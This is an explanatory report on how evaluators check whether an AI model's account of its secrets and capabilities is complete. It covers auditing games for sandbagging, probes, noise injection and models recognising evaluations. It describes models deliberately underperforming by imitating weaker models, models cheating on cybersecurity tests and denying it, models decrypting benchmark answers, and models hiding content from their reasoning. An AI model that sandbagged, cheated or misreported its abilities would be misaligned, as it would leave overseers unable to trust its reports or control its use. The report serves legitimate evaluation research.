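An item found by one of these methods can prove an account incomplete, but the evaluator first has to show that it reflects something the model knows. A model made to continue "My secret is:" will produce an answer even if it has no secret, just as some models output confessions to traits they lack. The evaluator can test for this by giving the same opening to a version of the model without the suspected secret. If the suspected secret is that the user is a woman, and this version also says so, the original answer is weak evidence. With a translation tool, the evaluator should also check that the item wasn't produced by the tool itself.

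Finding nothing is much harder to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why a translation may lack a piece of information:

- The activations do not contain it.
- They contain it, but mentioning it does little to help the second copy rebuild the activation, so training does not reward it.
- Mentioning it would help, but the tool has not yet learned to do so.

In the first case, the model may still hold the information but not have retrieved it, as when it refuses to name its word. The second case can get worse with training. As the tool's reconstructions improved, it became less likely to mention a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer.

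An evaluator can also miss knowledge by reading the wrong layer or too little of a reply. For six of the secret words that Bazzani and Mossing tested, their standard tool did better on an early layer than on the layer it was trained on. On the hidden-objective model, a tool that read activations from just before the middle layer mentioned reward models, but one that read them two-thirds of the way through did not. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in an evaluation. The translation tool detected this less often than reading the text did, apparently because the researchers had translated only 50 words or word fragments from replies that ran to thousands.

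A failed search should reassure her more if her method usually finds the secrets that exist. Suppose she thinks a model is as likely as not to be hiding something, and her method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 95 per cent of secrets, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden item from 50 per cent to 0.05/1.05, or about 5 per cent. If it finds 4 per cent, as prefilling did with the secret word, the probability falls only to 0.96/1.96, or about 49 per cent. She can measure the detection rate by planting secrets of the same kind in a copy of the model, but that rate applies to natural secrets only if they are as easy to find as the planted ones.

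## Checking a model's account of its capabilities

Abilities come in degrees, whereas a test model either holds a secret word or doesn't. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The model can't solve the problem reliably, but a user who tries ten times and can recognise the right answer will probably get it.

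The result also depends on the prompt, the tools, how much reasoning the model may write and any further training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests solved would take such a student about six minutes. Someone who knew only that the model was good at mathematics would not have known how much it could do without written working.

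A list of a model's abilities is also too coarse if it names only whole subjects. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied greatly between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, and that expertise in the subject did not explain the differences. It recommends checking a model on each task.

A claim that a model "can do" something needs to state an elicitation budget, which is how much help the model gets, as in "With a command line, ten attempts at each problem and training on one worked example, the model solves at least 50 of these 78 hacking challenges." A low score shows only what the model did within that budget, since a better prompt or more attempts might raise the score.

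High scores can mislead too. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases where the model recognised that it was taking a web research test and decrypted the answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks did cheat, and most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators should check how a model reached its answers before treating a high score as evidence of ability.

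### How well models predict their own success

A model that gives a wrong account of its abilities may simply have misjudged them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) measured this by asking models how likely they were to solve short tasks and separately having them attempt the tasks. It tested reasoning models on these tasks only with their reasoning switched off, because they could otherwise have solved a task while estimating their chances. Every model overestimated its success rate.

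Agents also misjudge longer tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) described command-line terminal tasks to models and asked them to estimate their probability of success before they took any action. On one set of tasks, the average prediction exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, the models lowered their predictions, but not by enough, and the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

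An overconfident model's predictions can still be informative if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it can solve. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks, and predicts a 90 per cent chance of success for each of those and 80 per cent for each of the rest. Its average prediction is 35 points too high, but an evaluator who knows the pattern can tell which tasks it will solve. If it predicted 85 per cent for every task, it would be just as overconfident, but the evaluator couldn't use its predictions to tell the tasks apart. Most models in the 2025 study did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Only the Claude models improved at this as their general capability rose, and most of them still did worse than several Llama and GPT models.

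Changing the wording of the question may help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that self-ratings of effort and ability predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks. Self-ratings can still be a weak guide, though. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that models' ratings of their own skill from a task description were comparatively unreliable.

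Overestimates make an account incorrect rather than incomplete. To check completeness, an evaluator needs to know what abilities the account leaves out, and these studies provide little evidence about such omissions because the researchers had already named the tasks. They do suggest that honest errors are usually overestimates, so if a model claims much less than it can do, ordinary overconfidence can't be the reason.

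A sandbagging model can give an account that matches its poor test score, so comparing the two won't expose it. A poor score that later improves doesn't prove sandbagging either. The first prompt may have been unsuitable, or a tool may have been missing. Developers may also have tried to remove a dangerous ability and only made it harder to reach. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026) reported that AISI had found models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously.

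### A game with five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could catch underperforming models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to judge them. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was there. Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign, but the red team had given some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

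The blue team gave a probability that each model was sandbagging, both overall and on particular tasks, including reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe. The team could compare each model with a small Llama model that it knew to be benign, but not with the other four. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal states, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

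| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right only about Oak in the first phase, and only about Cedar and Maple in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have been right about two or three of them on average. In its first report, the team described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed".

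The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because it could only win by giving at least 90 per cent to each sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent to each benign one. But its errors on Cedar and Yew were far too large for this to explain.

### Transcripts and prompts

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that researchers tried ten methods during and after an auditing game, and that the black-box methods had very little success.

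The blue team read Cedar's transcripts and found nothing suspicious in any of them, because Cedar imitated a weaker model. Asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted the trombones as one and answered 8 instead of 11. The small Llama model answered 6, so Cedar's mistake looked like one a weaker model would make. When given the password, Cedar answered correctly.

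Benign models, however, often looked suspicious. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model, with extra layers that made it look larger but did nothing. The blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size, so it was suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50 per cent on the science questions as a possible deliberate attempt to look average.

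The blue team also tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a benign one. But Cedar improved less than Yew and the small Llama model. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so the team could not use one benign model to judge how much improvement was normal for another. The team suspected Oak after it improved by eight percentage points on the hacking challenges, but similar evidence had also led the team to suspect benign models.

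The blue team also failed to get the models to disclose that they were sandbagging. It questioned them, tried to break down their refusals and had them write as the user. The last method had worked well on two of the three kinds of secret that Cywiński and colleagues planted in models. A model can underperform without storing the fact that it does so, and Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, suggest that writing as the user failed because the models had no strong representation of themselves as sandbagging.

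In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became somewhat suspicious of the other through prompting, and wrongly accused none of the benign models. The model caught through its transcripts had been trained on examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Reading transcripts is therefore still worthwhile because it can catch a model that sandbags obviously, but a transcript with no signs of sandbagging is weak evidence that a model is doing its best.

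### Probes of internal states

The blue team also trained probes, the simple classifiers described in the previous section, on activations from models it had told to play an honest or a dishonest character. It then applied the probes to the models' test answers. Cedar's deception scores were higher than the benign Llama model's on many tasks. Later analysis showed that Cedar's scores were also higher without the password than with it, even after the researchers accounted for whether its answers were right.

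This was the best evidence available in the first phase, but the team did not trust it enough to change its verdict on Cedar, partly because double negatives set off the probe on Baobab, which was benign. Maple's scores also looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

The probes did not work on Oak. The team discovered this when they told Oak to underperform and its deception scores did not rise, so they disregarded those probes. An evaluator can run the same check to find out whether a low probe score is meaningful for the model she is testing.

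After the game, the researchers trained probes directly on examples of sandbagging, and these did about as well as the deception probes. They also looked at sparse autoencoder features. In both Cedar and Oak, some of the most active features had labels about programming errors, hedging or refusing. But in the original Llama model both came from, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. An auditor relying on these features might therefore have accused the original model of sandbagging as well.

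### What training reveals and what it teaches

Training on the task itself worked best. For each model and test, the blue team chose one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem that the tested model found hard. The team trained the tested model on that transcript repeatedly and kept the version with the highest score. This restored Cedar's hidden performance on every task, with the largest improvements where Cedar had been underperforming most.

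The team ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges, the only task on which Oak underperformed. It trained Oak on reasoning and programming instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and lowered its suspicion from 93 to 49 per cent. When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking transcript, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training on a related task had been enough for Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks. For a model that hides one ability, the evaluator has to train on that ability, so she must already suspect that the model is hiding it.

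Another kind of training, which taught the models not to refuse harmful requests, revealed nothing and lowered most scores. Earlier studies had used it successfully on other password-locked models.

Successful training is hard to interpret because it can teach an ability as well as reveal one. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, improved by ten percentage points on the science questions, and the benign Llama model improved by ten on some of the reasoning puzzles. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100 per cent after seeing one game, because the opponent always made the same replies and a model could win by copying the moves.

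Even Oak's 35-point rise in hacking score may not all be hidden ability, since the password raised the score by only 13 points. The training may have added the other 22 or so by teaching Oak new skills, or by bringing out ability that the password did not unlock. In a real audit, the evaluator has no password and sees only the total rise.

These false positives matter most when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models are sandbagging, and training produces a large improvement in all five and in 19 of the other 95. The evaluator would flag 24 models, but only five of them, or 21 per cent, would be sandbagging. In the game, two in five models were sandbagging, so even a poor test would have been right about a larger share of the models it flagged.

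She can reduce the problem by giving the same training to a benign model of similar ability and checking whether the model she suspects improves much more. She should also test both on new problems that can't be solved by copying the example, such as tic-tac-toe games with different replies from the opponent. One worked example can teach a format or a tactic but not a whole course in chemistry, so a large improvement across many unrelated chemistry problems would be better evidence that the model already had the knowledge. Part of any improvement may also be luck, because the blue team kept whichever version scored highest. A final test on new problems would remove that effect.

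An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to determine whether training taught it an ability or revealed one it already had. If her account allows one training example for elicitation, it should include any ability that appears after that example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tests to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell which models were sandbagging.

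But the cause matters if she wants to know whether the model's account was honest. AISI says sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. It also says that outside testers sometimes lack the access needed to train a model, and that it may be impossible to write a perfect demonstration for open-ended work such as research. A model might also perform well wherever it seems to be in training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

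The game can't be used to estimate detection rates, because it had one blue team and only ten models, including those in the trial. Both sandbagging models in the final game were built from the same Llama model. Training had built in the behaviour, so they didn't have to reason about when to underperform. A model that had to work this out might leave traces in its written reasoning and be easier to catch, but it might also adapt to the tests.

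### Adding noise

Another method avoids the problem of teaching the model, because it adds only random numbers to the weights, which contain no information about chemistry or programming. In work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Tice and colleagues added this noise to a model and ran the same test again. The noise should lower the score of a model that is doing its best. If something in the weights is suppressing the right answers, the noise may disrupt the suppression before it disrupts the ability, and the score may rise.

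The measure is an improvement ratio:

ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

If a model scores 40 per cent without noise and 50 per cent at the best noise level, ξ is 1.25. Tice and colleagues found that adding noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models, depending on the random numbers drawn, but tended to lower the scores of benign models.

The test did less well when Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak after the game, using adapters to add a related form of noise. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the two sets of results overlapped. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tasks, but with the password its score sometimes rose almost as much. Models merely instructed to underperform typically had ratios of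 about 2.

One possible explanation is that a model following such an instruction has to recognise the right answer and then avoid it, and noise can easily disrupt the second step. Cedar and Oak had learned to answer as a weaker model would, which noise may disrupt less easily. Noise also helped only a little in the experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, though they added it to activations and were looking for secrets rather than abilities.

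A ratio above 1 can also arise by chance, because it uses the best of several results. Suppose a model would answer half of all questions correctly at any noise level, and the evaluator tests five noise levels on 100 different questions each. Each score has a standard error of five percentage points, so the best of the five will average about 56 per cent. The ratio would then be about 1.12, higher than the average Taylor and colleagues found for sandbagging, even though the noise had no effect.

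An evaluator should pick the best noise level on one set of questions and measure the improvement on another. If the score also rises on the second set, the model probably had ability that the original test missed, though the reason may be a poor prompt rather than sandbagging. The evaluator also needs access to the weights and enough computing power for many repetitions, which can be expensive when each task takes an agent hours.

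### Tests that a model recognises

A test is a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and models increasingly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

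Other measurements give very different figures because they count different things. In its own audits, Anthropic used a judge model to look for signs in Mythos 5.2's internal states that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. AISI's 96 per cent also includes cases where the thought of being tested may have changed nothing. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

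Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for an earlier version, a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without mentioning it. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, so an evaluator should not conclude that a model failed to recognise a test just because it didn't mention it.

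Chinese models have this problem too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their awareness of being tested rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the American level. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted that its scenario was probably fictional.

Awareness of being tested can affect results in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell sharply, from 34 to 7 per cent, while the share for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

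*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one might expect from a model trying to look good. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

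In another experiment, telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed both that the task was a test and that the benchmark was about behaviour. Evaluators comparing prompts should therefore vary the stated purpose, not only the word "evaluation".

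These results also limit what an evaluator can learn from a model's account of itself during a test. If Mythos 5.2 denies a capability in a test, the denial shows how it answers when it is probably considering that it is being tested. Repeating the question in the test doesn't rule out a different answer to a customer. Similarly, a model that often admits its faults in tests may do so because it treats the tests as checks of its honesty, and it may admit fewer faults elsewhere.

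Looking only at the runs in which the model shows no awareness doesn't solve the problem. If the model showed awareness in 96 per cent of 500 runs, only about 20 would be left. If it disclosed an ability in ten of those 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its disclosure rate would run from 30 to 70 per cent. The model may also have recognised the test in some of the 20 without saying so, and those runs may involve unusual tasks.

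Developers can make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method that starts from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. These conversations should give a new model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would. An evaluator could add a question about the model's abilities where a customer might ask one, such as before handing over a large programming job.

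Logs of ordinary use also provide an independent record of abilities. If an evaluator asks a model whether it can write code for graphics chips and the answer is no, she can search the logs for working code of that kind. One example would prove that the model had the ability in those conditions, and she could then ask again with the same tools and number of attempts. The logs will contain no evidence about abilities that no customer has asked for, so she would have to test for those with training or another form of elicitation.
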